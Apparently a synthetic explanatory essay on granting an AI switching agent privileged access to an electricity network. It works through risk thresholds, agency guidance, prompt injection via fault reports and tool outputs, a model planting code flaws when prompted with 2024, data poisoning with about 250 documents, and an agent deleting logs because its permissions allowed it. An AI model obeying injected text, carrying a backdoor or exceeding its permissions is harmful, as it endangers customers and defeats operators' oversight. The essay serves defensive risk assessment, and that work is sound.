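# Deciding whether an AI system may hold privileged access to critical assets, and how much risk may remain

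## What privileged access means, and why some risk always remains

In a 2024 workshop report on AI in critical infrastructure, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that operators of power grids, water works and cloud networks have long used AI, mostly to predict faults and spot unusual activity. It named AI agents that perform actions in response to a user's prompt as one of the newer developments. A program that flags a failing transformer leaves the next step to an engineer, whereas an agent can take that step itself if the operator gives it the permissions. Whether the operator should do so, and how much risk may remain if it does, depends on a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

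### Four terms

A *critical asset* is a system whose failure or misuse would seriously harm people, an essential service or national security. A substation that supplies a town's only hospital is one. The term is narrower than critical infrastructure, which *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines by sector: energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. An electricity distributor belongs to the energy sector, but its meeting-room booking system is not a critical asset.

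*Operational technology*, or OT, means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The controller that opens a circuit breaker at the substation is OT, but the billing database is not. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT broadly in its 2023 guide to OT security and includes building automation and door access systems.

*Privileged access* is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as changing configurations, controlling equipment, managing accounts or deleting records. A call-centre clerk at the distributor can see that a street has lost its supply, while a control engineer can send the command that restores it. NIST defines a *privileged user* as one who is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions. This definition makes trust a consequence of authorisation and does not explain the basis for that trust. Employees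 usually go through hiring checks, training and supervised practice first. NIST's definition of *privilege* allows any "entity" to hold a right, so a program can hold one too, even though it has no such history.

An *AI agent* is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. In most current agents the model is a large language model, which produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time. In their joint guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies list the other parts as external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. For example, an agent might operate switches for an electricity distributor. It reads fault reports and the network diagram, works out how to route supply around a damaged cable, and sends the switching commands. The distributor and its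 agent are invented, and every figure about them is illustrative. In this example, a *harmful command* is a switching command that would cut supply if it took effect.

### Where the agent would sit

Industrial operators commonly divide their networks into levels according to the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators are at Level 0, and the local controllers that drive them are at Level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens that people use to monitor and control a process. Level 3 holds the systems that oversee a whole site, and Levels 4 and 5 hold the business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive models at Levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported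 from the operational technology (OT) network. NIST advises firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 and 0. The switching agent would need to send commands to Level 2, so granting its request means building a path, however well guarded, across a boundary the levels are meant to protect.

### What older automation could offer

Automated systems have had this kind of access for decades. Much of this automation runs on ladder logic, a notation that looks like an electrical diagram. Each line, or rung, lists conditions and the output that follows when all of them are met. For example, a rung might close a breaker only if the earthing switch is open, the maintenance lock is off, the voltage is within range and an operator has given the command.

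An engineer can read that rung and see what it does. She can also test it completely, since four yes-or-no conditions make sixteen combinations. Twenty conditions make about a million, which a simulator can still test. Because the same input gives the same output, a result from the test bench also holds in the field. Real control programs have bugs, and they contain timers and stored values that make them harder to test completely. But an engineer who finds a bug can usually identify the line that caused it, correct it and repeat the test.

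Safety regulation relies on these properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. The same properties help network security. NIST describes OT traffic as more "repeatable, predictable, and designed" than office traffic, which makes an odd message easier to notice.

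### Which of these assurances fail for an agent

Nobody can read a language model's rules the way an engineer reads a rung of ladder logic. The model's files contain billions of numbers, and no line corresponds to a rule such as "do not close onto an earthed cable". CISA and its partners warn that this opacity makes auditing difficult, and they leave open whether current explanation tools would be adequate for operational technology.

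Testing cannot be complete either, because the input is free text. Fault reports, engineers' notes and the output of other programs can be worded in any way, and the wording can affect how an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents each task in five equivalent phrasings and found that many models were still sensitive to the wording, although the latest ones did modestly better. ASD's ACSC and its partners believe that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

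Repeatability is more complicated. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of tokens, and a user can often switch it off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token. The output may still vary. Computers round numbers during arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests into batches. The lab's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. When they computed one row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048, the answer changed. A server under heavy load forms larger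 batches, so one customer's output can depend on how many other customers are sending requests. The differences are generally tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. From that token on, the two answers may diverge.

Engineers can make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab published calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that builds on them. An operator that runs its own model could therefore require repeatable output, and probably should so that it can investigate incidents.

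However, repeatability alone gives less assurance than it seems to. A repeatable agent gives the same answer to the same text, but a live network rarely produces the same text twice, because times, loads and fault descriptions change. An agent that answered yesterday's report correctly may still answer wrongly when one word is different. Repeatability was valuable in ladder logic because engineers could also read the rules and cover the combinations of inputs.

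To measure how consistent agents are, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose a good deal. Agents tended to pick the same types of action from run to run but vary the order. That would matter a great deal in electrical switching, where earthing a cable before isolating it causes a short circuit.

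The study tested only web research and airline customer service, with one software set-up for each, so its results can't provide a failure rate for grid switching. Some of the variation is also ordinary sampling, since the reasoning models in the study offer no temperature setting. The study also found fewer rule violations among recent models. It is good evidence that higher accuracy does not ensure consistency, but weak evidence about any particular industrial agent.

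### Risk before and after safeguards

Determinism cannot be a precondition for privileged access, because people don't meet that standard either. Nobody can read a contractor's mind, test him in every situation or count on him to act identically on two mornings, yet distributors still give contractors the keys to substations. This precedent is less reassuring about agents, because a contractor works at human speed, answers personally for what he does and makes his own mistakes, whereas every copy of an agent shares the same flaws. Thapa and colleagues list human-paced decisions among the traditional assumptions of infrastructure security.

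The contractor is still the easiest way into the vocabulary of risk. CISA and its partners use risk in the usual engineering sense, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. *Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguard is applied. Imagine that the distributor gave a master key to anyone who turned up in a high-visibility jacket, and that one visit in 50 ended in a serious incident: an electrocution, a theft of copper, a breaker opened by mistake. (These figures are illustrative too.)

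The distributor instead checks the contractor's background, trains him, issues a key that opens only one gate, and keeps the control room locked. Suppose that serious incidents fall to one in every 5,000 visits. Some risk remains because a vetted contractor can still lose his key, for example. This is the *residual risk*, which NIST defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied".

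The *risk threshold* is the level of residual risk above which the organisation refuses or withdraws access. The handbook entry *risk and risk management* describes the same idea as an upper bound on tolerable residual risk. If the distributor's threshold is one serious incident in 2,000 visits, the contractor gets his key.

But nobody can see a one-in-2,000 risk by looking at a contractor. The distributor therefore needs *acceptance criteria*, which are conditions stated in advance that anyone can check and that the contractor must meet before he gets access. For example, he must have passed the safety course within the past year, and his key must open only the outer gate. The criteria are only as good as the reasons for thinking that a contractor who meets them falls below the threshold. Those reasons rest on decades of accident records for contractors, but the operator has to assemble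 them almost from nothing for a switching agent.

### Why "prove it is safe" cannot be the criterion

In a passage on planning for incidents in its December 2025 guidance, CISA states that "risk cannot be reduced to zero; incidents are inevitable." The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies assert this without arguing for it. Some risk remains because tests cover only a sample of the situations an agent will meet, inspecting the model does not reveal its rules, and every safeguard around it can fail. The agencies' immediate advice is to prepare for failure. They still seek to limit the risk, and the later guidance on agents would confine agents to low-risk tasks.

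Proving that an AI agent is safe would require showing that it behaves safely on every input it could ever receive. No one can show this, so an operator that consistently required proof would refuse every request, including harmless ones, and would have to dismiss its contractors and control engineers on the same grounds. More likely, someone under pressure to deliver would call a good set of test results "proof". The real standard would then be whatever those tests happened to measure, with no record that anyone had chosen it. Mature safety fields avoid this problem by setting a numerical target for risk. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is extremely strict but not zero.

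The concern behind the demand is sound. An operator should refuse access to some assets altogether, and can do so without any proof, on the ground that the residual risk exceeds its threshold. Engineers can also get close to proof for small parts of the system. An *interlock*, a device or program independent of the AI system that blocks commands which break a fixed safety rule, can be simple enough for them to read and test in full. Those checks support a claim about the interlock, but they support a claim about the agent only for the behavior the rule covers. Refusing access also carries risk, because engineers switching by hand during a storm also send wrong commands, and customers wait longer for power to return.

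### Why "we accept some risk" is not enough either

Once an organisation gives up on proof, it needs to state how much risk it accepts and over what period, because rates that sound small can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose the switching agent sends 50 commands a day, or 18,250 a year. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the agent sends nearly two harmful commands a year, and if one in 1,000 is harmful, it sends about 18.

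A statement of how much risk may remain must also specify what could be harmed, because a command that darkens one street for ten minutes and a command that cuts off the hospital count equally in an error rate. It must also identify who bears the loss. The distributor saves on staff and restores supply faster, while a customer who depends on a ventilator at home carries a risk that she never agreed to and may never hear of. A usable statement might allow at most one harmful command a year to take effect anywhere on the network, and at most one in fifty years on the circuits that feed the hospital. Those figures may be wrong, and choosing better ones is a separate subject, but an engineer can test a design against them and a regulator can object to them.

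Even careful official guidance can omit a numerical limit on errors. CISA and its partners, for example, include a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The assessment sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness, and it caps network load at 80% of bandwidth. But its only requirement for errors is that false alarms be "rare", and it sets no limit on the one risk it names, the premature replacement of equipment. These omissions may do little harm when a system only advises on maintenance, but a limit on errors is the most important figure for an agent that can operate the equipment itself.

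The operator therefore first describes exactly which permissions the agent would hold and over which assets, then works out what could go wrong. Next, it sets the limit on residual risk before anyone has seen a test result, because a limit chosen afterwards is likely to fit whatever the tests showed. It then chooses access controls, tests the agent against the acceptance criteria, arranges monitoring, and sets the conditions for withdrawing access. Finally, a named person, the *authorising official*, accepts the residual risk on the organisation's behalf or turns the request down.

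## Describing the request and ruling out what should not be granted

In one sentence, the distributor's control-room manager requests an agent that diagnoses faults and operates switches. She expects it to take about 20,000 switching actions a year, slightly more than the 50 a day assumed so far. Any one of them could cut supply to up to 40,000 customers. These figures are also illustrative. The request is too broad to approve or refuse sensibly, because it covers both reading a fault report and sending current down a cable that a repair crew may be touching.

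When a digger cuts a buried cable, a breaker trips and everyone on that circuit loses power, including customers whose stretch of cable is undamaged. An engineer finds the damage and opens the switches on either side of it. She then closes a switch elsewhere so a neighbouring circuit supplies the undamaged stretch. If she closes it too early, current flows into the damage and the neighbouring circuit trips as well.

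### Listing single actions

Calling the system an agent tells the distributor little about the danger. It is more useful to check, for each step of work, whether the system can only read data or also write it. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article, describes two systems. One, from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, works in a grid control room but only reads data. The other, a pilot at a distribution company, helps with network planning and copies details from documents into the planning records. A company that banned agents only from the control room would block the read-only system and allow the one that writes to the planning records.

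*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a fuller scheme that sorts deployments by context, affordances and permissions. The context is the task and where the system performs it. Affordances are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as a network connection to the switches. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with those resources, such as sending the command to open the switches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists an AI's permissions and the importance of the systems it can reach among the factors that determine how severe a loss of control could become.

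Apollo's researchers advise operators to ask whether the task needs each affordance and permission, and to remove any it does not need. In their example, an AI assistant manages an email inbox. They remove its internet access because the user can supply any facts a reply needs. They also let it archive messages instead of deleting them, which tidies the inbox just as well without losing any messages. The example has much lower stakes than a power network, and it leaves out attackers who send malicious emails. The researchers list as an open question which permissions high-stakes uses strictly need. The scheme's questions are useful to the distributor, but its own engineers have to determine which affordances and permissions the task needs.

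The list also has to cover everything the agent's account would allow, not only what the manager has in mind. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a fictional example in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install software patches. A user asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. If someone had listed "delete log entries" beforehand, the organisation would probably have noticed that patching doesn't require that permission.

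The distributor's list might look like this:

| Action | Asset | Reads, recommends or acts | Worst credible outcome | Reversible? | How fast harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read fault reports, meter data and switch positions | Control-room data | Reads | An attacker obtains a detailed map of the network | No | Weeks or months |
| Propose a switching plan | Switches, through an engineer | Recommends | The engineer follows a wrong plan and 40,000 customers lose supply | Supply yes, harm during the outage no | Minutes |
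| Open a switch | Switches and breakers | Acts | 40,000 customers lose supply | Supply yes, harm during the outage no | Under a second |
| Close a switch | Switches and breakers | Acts | An overload cuts off 40,000 customers, or current reaches a repair crew | Supply yes, a death no | Under a second for the crew, minutes for an overload |
| Remove the tag that marks a line as under repair | Safety records | Acts | Someone closes a switch and electrocutes the crew | No | Minutes or hours |
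| Change the settings that determine when a breaker trips | Protection devices | Acts | A later fault destroys equipment and spreads | Settings yes, damage no | At the next fault, perhaps months later |
| Delete or edit switching records | Switching log | Acts | Nobody can reconstruct an accident | Only from a separate copy | At the next investigation |
| Change its own permissions | Account system | Acts | Any outcome above | Permissions yes, resulting harm no | Minutes |

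An engineer fills in the fourth column by assuming that the action happens at the worst plausible moment and that no safeguard stops it, so the column describes the consequences used to assess inherent risk. "Credible" excludes outcomes that depend on a chain of coincidences. For example, opening one switch could black out everyone supplied by the largest substation, but not the whole country.

A command can be reversible even when the harm it causes is not. An engineer can close a wrongly opened switch within minutes, but that doesn't help a customer whose ventilator stopped in the meantime. The list should record whether the command and its harm can each be reversed, because the ability to undo a command is easy to mistake for a safeguard.

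How quickly an action can cause harm determines which safeguards can work. A person watching a screen cannot stop a switch that opens in under a second, so any check has to come before the command. A wrong breaker setting can do more damage than a wrongly opened switch, but it may have no effect for months, and a nightly comparison with the approved settings would catch it.

The term *harmful command* covers commands that would cut supply, and closing a switch can do that by overloading a cable. Closing a switch can also kill someone without cutting anyone's supply. A count of harmful commands would miss that danger, so the distributor has to deal with it separately.

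The reading and recommending rows carry less risk than the others, but they are not risk-free. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills and miss safety information that the AI missed. If a tired engineer approves every plan, the agent is in effect acting on its own. For reading, the agencies prefer designs that push data out of the operational technology (OT) network, so that the AI system has no persistent access into it.

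The table has no column for likelihood, so it is not yet a risk assessment. That omission is common. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed 17 federal assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. All 17 identified uses of AI, but none measured both how bad an event would be and how likely it was, and all but one left out likelihood altogether. The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and the official template did not fully cover likelihood. The distributor has not yet studied the threats or tested the agent, so it can leave the column out for now, but it should not rank the rows by risk until it has filled the column in.

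### What the agent has to beat

CISA and its partners set out a business-case test in their December 2025 guidance. An operator should ask whether AI suits the need better than other technologies, and whether an established capability would do before considering anything more novel. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost, the effect on safety, and whether the organisation can maintain the system and defend the extra hardware and software that come with it. The fictional generator assessment that accompanies the test does not make this comparison, because it names no alternative to AI.

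ASD's ACSC and its partners would first ask whether the organisation could reduce or drop a repetitive task. Some of the 20,000 switching actions may exist only because nobody has revised an old maintenance schedule.

For the remaining actions, the distributor can leave switching to engineers, use a conventional program with fixed rules, let an agent advise the engineers, or let the agent act. Suppose a fixed program already handles ordinary faults within a minute but fails on about 300 irregular faults a year, for example when two cables fail together or a sensor sends meaningless readings. Each irregular fault leaves 2,000 customers without power. Engineers take 60 minutes to restore supply alone and 15 minutes with an agent's advice, while an agent that acts takes five.

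Over a year, customers would lose 600,000 hours of supply with engineers alone, 150,000 with an advising agent and 50,000 with an acting one. The acting agent would save 550,000 customer-hours compared with engineers alone, but only 100,000 compared with the advising agent.

One harmful command that blacked out all 40,000 customers for an hour would cause 40,000 customer-hours of outage. If the distributor compares the acting agent with engineers alone, as a vendor will prefer, the agent could send nearly 14 extra commands like this a year, or about one in 1,450 of its actions, before it did more harm than good. If the comparison is with the advising agent, the limit falls to two and a half a year, or one in 8,000.

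These are break-even points, not acceptable rates. They give an hour without power the same weight in a hospital as in a holiday cottage. They also cover only the irregular faults, while most of the 20,000 actions are planned maintenance, where nobody is waiting for power to be restored and the agent mainly saves staff time.

Utilities can already use AI for advice without giving it control. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is developing tools with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to help grid operators make decisions during hurricanes, wildfires and attacks, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The US utility Duke Energy uses AWS's agents to prepare studies of new grid connections. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that conventional simulation software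 does the calculations and engineers make the final decisions. AWS, which sells the agents, claims that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours, but this figure is for planning work, where reviewers have time to catch mistakes. Neither project shows how much time advice saves during a fault, so the distributor would have to measure this in its own control room.

### Whether to consider such access at all

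Six national cyber agencies have advised against the kind of access the manager wants. On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). They write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Operating a switch that can black out 40,000 customers is not a low-risk task in the ordinary sense.

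Yet the same document contains a good deal of advice that makes sense only if agents go beyond low-risk work. The agencies recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy". They want a human to approve high-impact actions and organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also ask for short-lived credentials for privileged actions, which an agent restricted to low-risk work would hardly need.

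The agencies don't say whether "low-risk" refers to inherent or residual risk. Strong enough safeguards might bring switching within the advice if they mean residual risk, but no safeguard could if they mean inherent risk. The restriction may also be temporary, since the agencies conclude by telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. CISA's announcement omits the low-risk rule and lists only the advice against broad or unrestricted access.

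The most natural reading is that the document sets a default against critical access today and describes how an organisation might relax it later. On that reading, a distributor that lets an agent operate switches in 2026 is departing from the advice of all six agencies. It may do so, since the document is a recommendation, but it should write down why its case is different.

The case for access rests mainly on speed. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in the trade magazine POWER that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a grid that changes faster than people can respond, where operators already use AI to isolate faults. The US Department of Energy has also shown interest. In July 2026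 it announced 278 research projects, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

This evidence supports less than it first appears to. Simonovich, whose employer sells to the industry, wants AI to find and fix security holes but does not argue for letting agents run equipment. The Department of Energy's award shows that officials want to know whether the idea works. RAND's researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that software that reduces energy use in large buildings more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. But that software adjusts heating and cooling. A third application they studied, automatic control of wind turbines, saved almost nothing.

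RAND's other findings are reasons not to rush. An AI system could act erratically in a natural disaster that its training data barely covers, and the distributor would most want fast switching during a storm. RAND researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As more operators gained AI, the whole grid began to perform worse, because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. A distributor that tested its agent only on its own network would miss this effect.

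Speed alone does not justify using an agent, since a fixed program is faster. Supporters of access need to show that fixed rules cannot handle a particular set of faults, that waiting for an engineer to approve a plan does real harm, and that the agent's own errors would do less harm than the delay. They need to show this for storms as well as quiet days. The distributor could collect much of that evidence while the agent only advises.

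Opponents also have to support their position, and showing that an agent can fail isn't enough, because engineers fail too. They could show that residual risk would stay above the threshold even with the strongest practicable safeguards, or that current tests are too weak to tell. The agencies argue that current tests are too weak, and at present that argument is strong. It would weaken if evaluation methods improved, so opponents who want a permanent ban need a different argument.

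Until one side has made its case, the distributor should refuse the agent control and keep it as an adviser. Waiting loses 100,000 customer-hours a year in the illustrative figures, but the distributor can still grant access next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competitive pressure may push organisations to loosen limits on permissions where safeguards are costly or slow to develop.

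### Grounds for refusing outright

Some actions should be removed from the list before anyone spends money on testing. The clearest published exclusion is in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons regardless of the benefits and safeguards, because some risk always remains and even a tiny risk is too much where the loss would be absolute. Very few requests meet that description, and nothing on the distributor's list does. The playbook does count critical infrastructure among its high-stakes settings, where a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread before anyone can respond. For most of those settings, it recommends closer analysis and narrower permissions, with rejection if the remaining risks outweigh the benefits.

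CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. Removing the tag from a line under repair and changing the settings that determine when a breaker trips are both safety decisions, so the distributor should not let the agent do either. It should also refuse to let the agent replace the protection devices themselves, because they must react to a fault within a fraction of a second and a language model usually takes longer than that to write a sentence.

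An agent should also be unable to change its own limits. ASD's ACSC and its partners would bar agents from modifying their own privileges and would keep them in environments where they cannot write to the logs. Every later safeguard depends on this rule, because an agent that can widen its permissions can act beyond its list of actions, and nobody can check what it did if it can edit the log. The distributor should likewise give the agent no means of altering any interlock.

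A plainer reason to refuse access is that something simpler already does the job. The fixed program restores supply after ordinary faults within a minute, so giving that work to the agent would add risk without saving time.

Closing a switch is harder to classify. It could kill a crew member before anyone could intervene, and harm that is both irreversible and that fast would normally be enough for a refusal. But an agent that could only open switches could never restore supply. The distributor can instead narrow the permission with an interlock that blocks any closing command on a line that carries a repair tag. If the distributor can't build an interlock that reads the tags reliably, it should refuse the closing action too.

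Some of these refusals should last longer than others. An agent should not be allowed to edit the record of its own actions, however much language models improve. The ban on safety decisions rests partly on how unreliable the models are now, so the distributor should record when it made the ban and what evidence would justify reconsidering it. The distributor can decide the remaining requests separately. It could let the agent read copied data and propose plans within months, but wait to decide whether the agent may open and close switches until there is a limit on the risk and evidence that the agent meets it.

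## Threats that inspection cannot rule out: hostile input and hidden tampering

The distributor's list of actions still lacks a column for likelihood. For accidents, the distributor can start from an error rate, since an agent that mishandles one ordinary fault in a thousand will probably continue to do so. That rate does not predict how the agent will behave under attack, because an attacker chooses the wording, the moment and the switch. He can put hostile text into the material the agent reads, or tamper with the model before the distributor buys it. The distributor can reduce both dangers, but no examination of the agent can rule out either. Agents can also overstep their limits without an attacker, but that is a separate problem.

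### Why a model can take data for an instruction

*Prompt injection* is text placed in the material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting a CV for it to read.

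The switching agent would read a lot of text from outsiders, including customers' fault reports from a web form, repair crews' notes, and work plans emailed by contractors. The agent's software joins this text to the distributor's own instructions and passes everything to the model as one sequence of text. Developers can insert a marker where the customer's words begin, but the marker is also text, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat what follows as information rather than instructions.

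David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent of the fix for a similar-looking attack on databases. For years, attackers could type a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form and have the database run it. Engineers solved this by sending the program's command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Language models, he argued, contain no separation between data and instructions to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, and each of these makes an attack less likely to work. A filter that blocks known phrases does less, because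 an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

He writes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated. He bases this on how current models work, not on measurements, and a future design that kept instructions and data apart could prove him wrong. But the distributor would be buying a current model, so his practical advice still applies. He recommends treating prompt injection as a residual risk and considering not using a language model if the system cannot tolerate that risk.

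### The confused deputy

If the wording of a customer's fault report leads the agent to open a circuit breaker, the customer has used the agent's privileges to do something he could not do himself. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on his behalf. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually fix this by making the program check who is asking. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because this fix isn't available. The customer's words and the manager's words arrive in the same sequence, and the model may act on either.

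He therefore advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This changes how the distributor should read its list, because the "worst credible outcome" column excluded anything that needs a chain of coincidences, and an attacker can cause such outcomes deliberately. For example, an attacker can wait for a storm, cut the circuit that feeds the hospital, and also open the switch that would have restored its supply.

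Hostile text can come from an AI system's own tools as well as from the public. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies point out that a tool can often send text back to the model, and that this text can contain instructions. An attacker could therefore also reach the distributor's system through a weather feed or a mapping service, even if nobody thinks of either as a source of instructions.

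David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent from operating any switch once it had read a customer's report. The distributor would then have to use access controls to keep customers' free text away from whatever part of the system sends commands.

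### Reading a vendor's success rate

A vendor may offer reassurance that only one attack in 1,000 succeeded in testing. The distributor also needs to know how many attempts a real attacker would get. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 1,000, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. An attacker could make 3,000 attempts in a few weeks through a web form that accepts fault reports from anyone at any hour.

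Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve his next message and raise his chances. But David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a run of failed commands may alert the operator. The formula is a rough guide to how quickly small probabilities add up, and the distributor should therefore be suspicious of any success rate quoted per attempt.

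The rate also applies only to the set-up that was tested. The distributor should ask which version of the model the vendor tested, which defences were switched on, how many attempts the testers made, and whether they adapted their attacks to those defences. A result is weak evidence about this system if it comes from last year's model, from a customer-service agent that cannot operate anything, or from a test with a filter that the distributor does not plan to install.

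### How a backdoor gets into a model

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behaviour hidden in a model by tampering that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Between 2019 and the mid-2020s, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find ways of detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results and describes three places where an attacker can intervene: the training data, the finished weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the model's architecture.

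Poisoning the training data is the most common method of hidden tampering in the research literature. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting its training text. If some of that text always pairs a certain phrase with a certain behaviour, the model learns the pairing. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, where outsiders can edit pages. Attackers may also reach the finished model, either as employees with legitimate access or through faults in the platform that hosts it. Researchers at the security company Wiz found faults in two hosting platforms, run by SAP and Hugging Face, that let them into customers' private AI files.

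Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a million test prompts with a hundred three-word sequences each would cover less than one in a million of them.

A trigger can also be a situation. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into its code when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the model on attacks sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. A switching agent with a similar backdoor could pass every exercise in a simulator and misbehave only in live service.

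### How little poison is enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers do, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times.

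The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became when the trigger was present. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

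A similar pattern held in *fine-tuning*, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Here the researchers planted a more worrying behaviour, complying with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models still behaved normally. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

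One person could write 250 documents, so these results suggest that poisoning can take little effort, but they do not show that one person could plant a command to black out a hospital. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues leave open whether it takes more documents to teach more complex behaviours, such as a harmful action by an agent in a specific context. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models "of any size", but the largest models in the experiments had 13 billion parameters.

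The result means that a buyer such as the distributor can't assume that a large volume of training text makes a few bad pages harmless. Even gibberish from the agent would matter during a storm, because the engineers would lose its help just when they were relying on it.

### How TrojAI looked for backdoors

TrojAI's organisers worked on the problem of judging a finished model without control over its training, as a buyer must. In each round, testers at NIST and other institutions prepared a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. Most of the methods fell into two families.

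*Weight analysis* checks a model's weights for statistical traces of tampering. A program computes figures such as the average, spread and largest values for each layer. It does this for many models known to be clean or poisoned, and learns which patterns are associated with poisoning. It can then check a suspect model quickly, without running it. But it needs a collection of similar models to learn from, and it works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread small changes over many weights.

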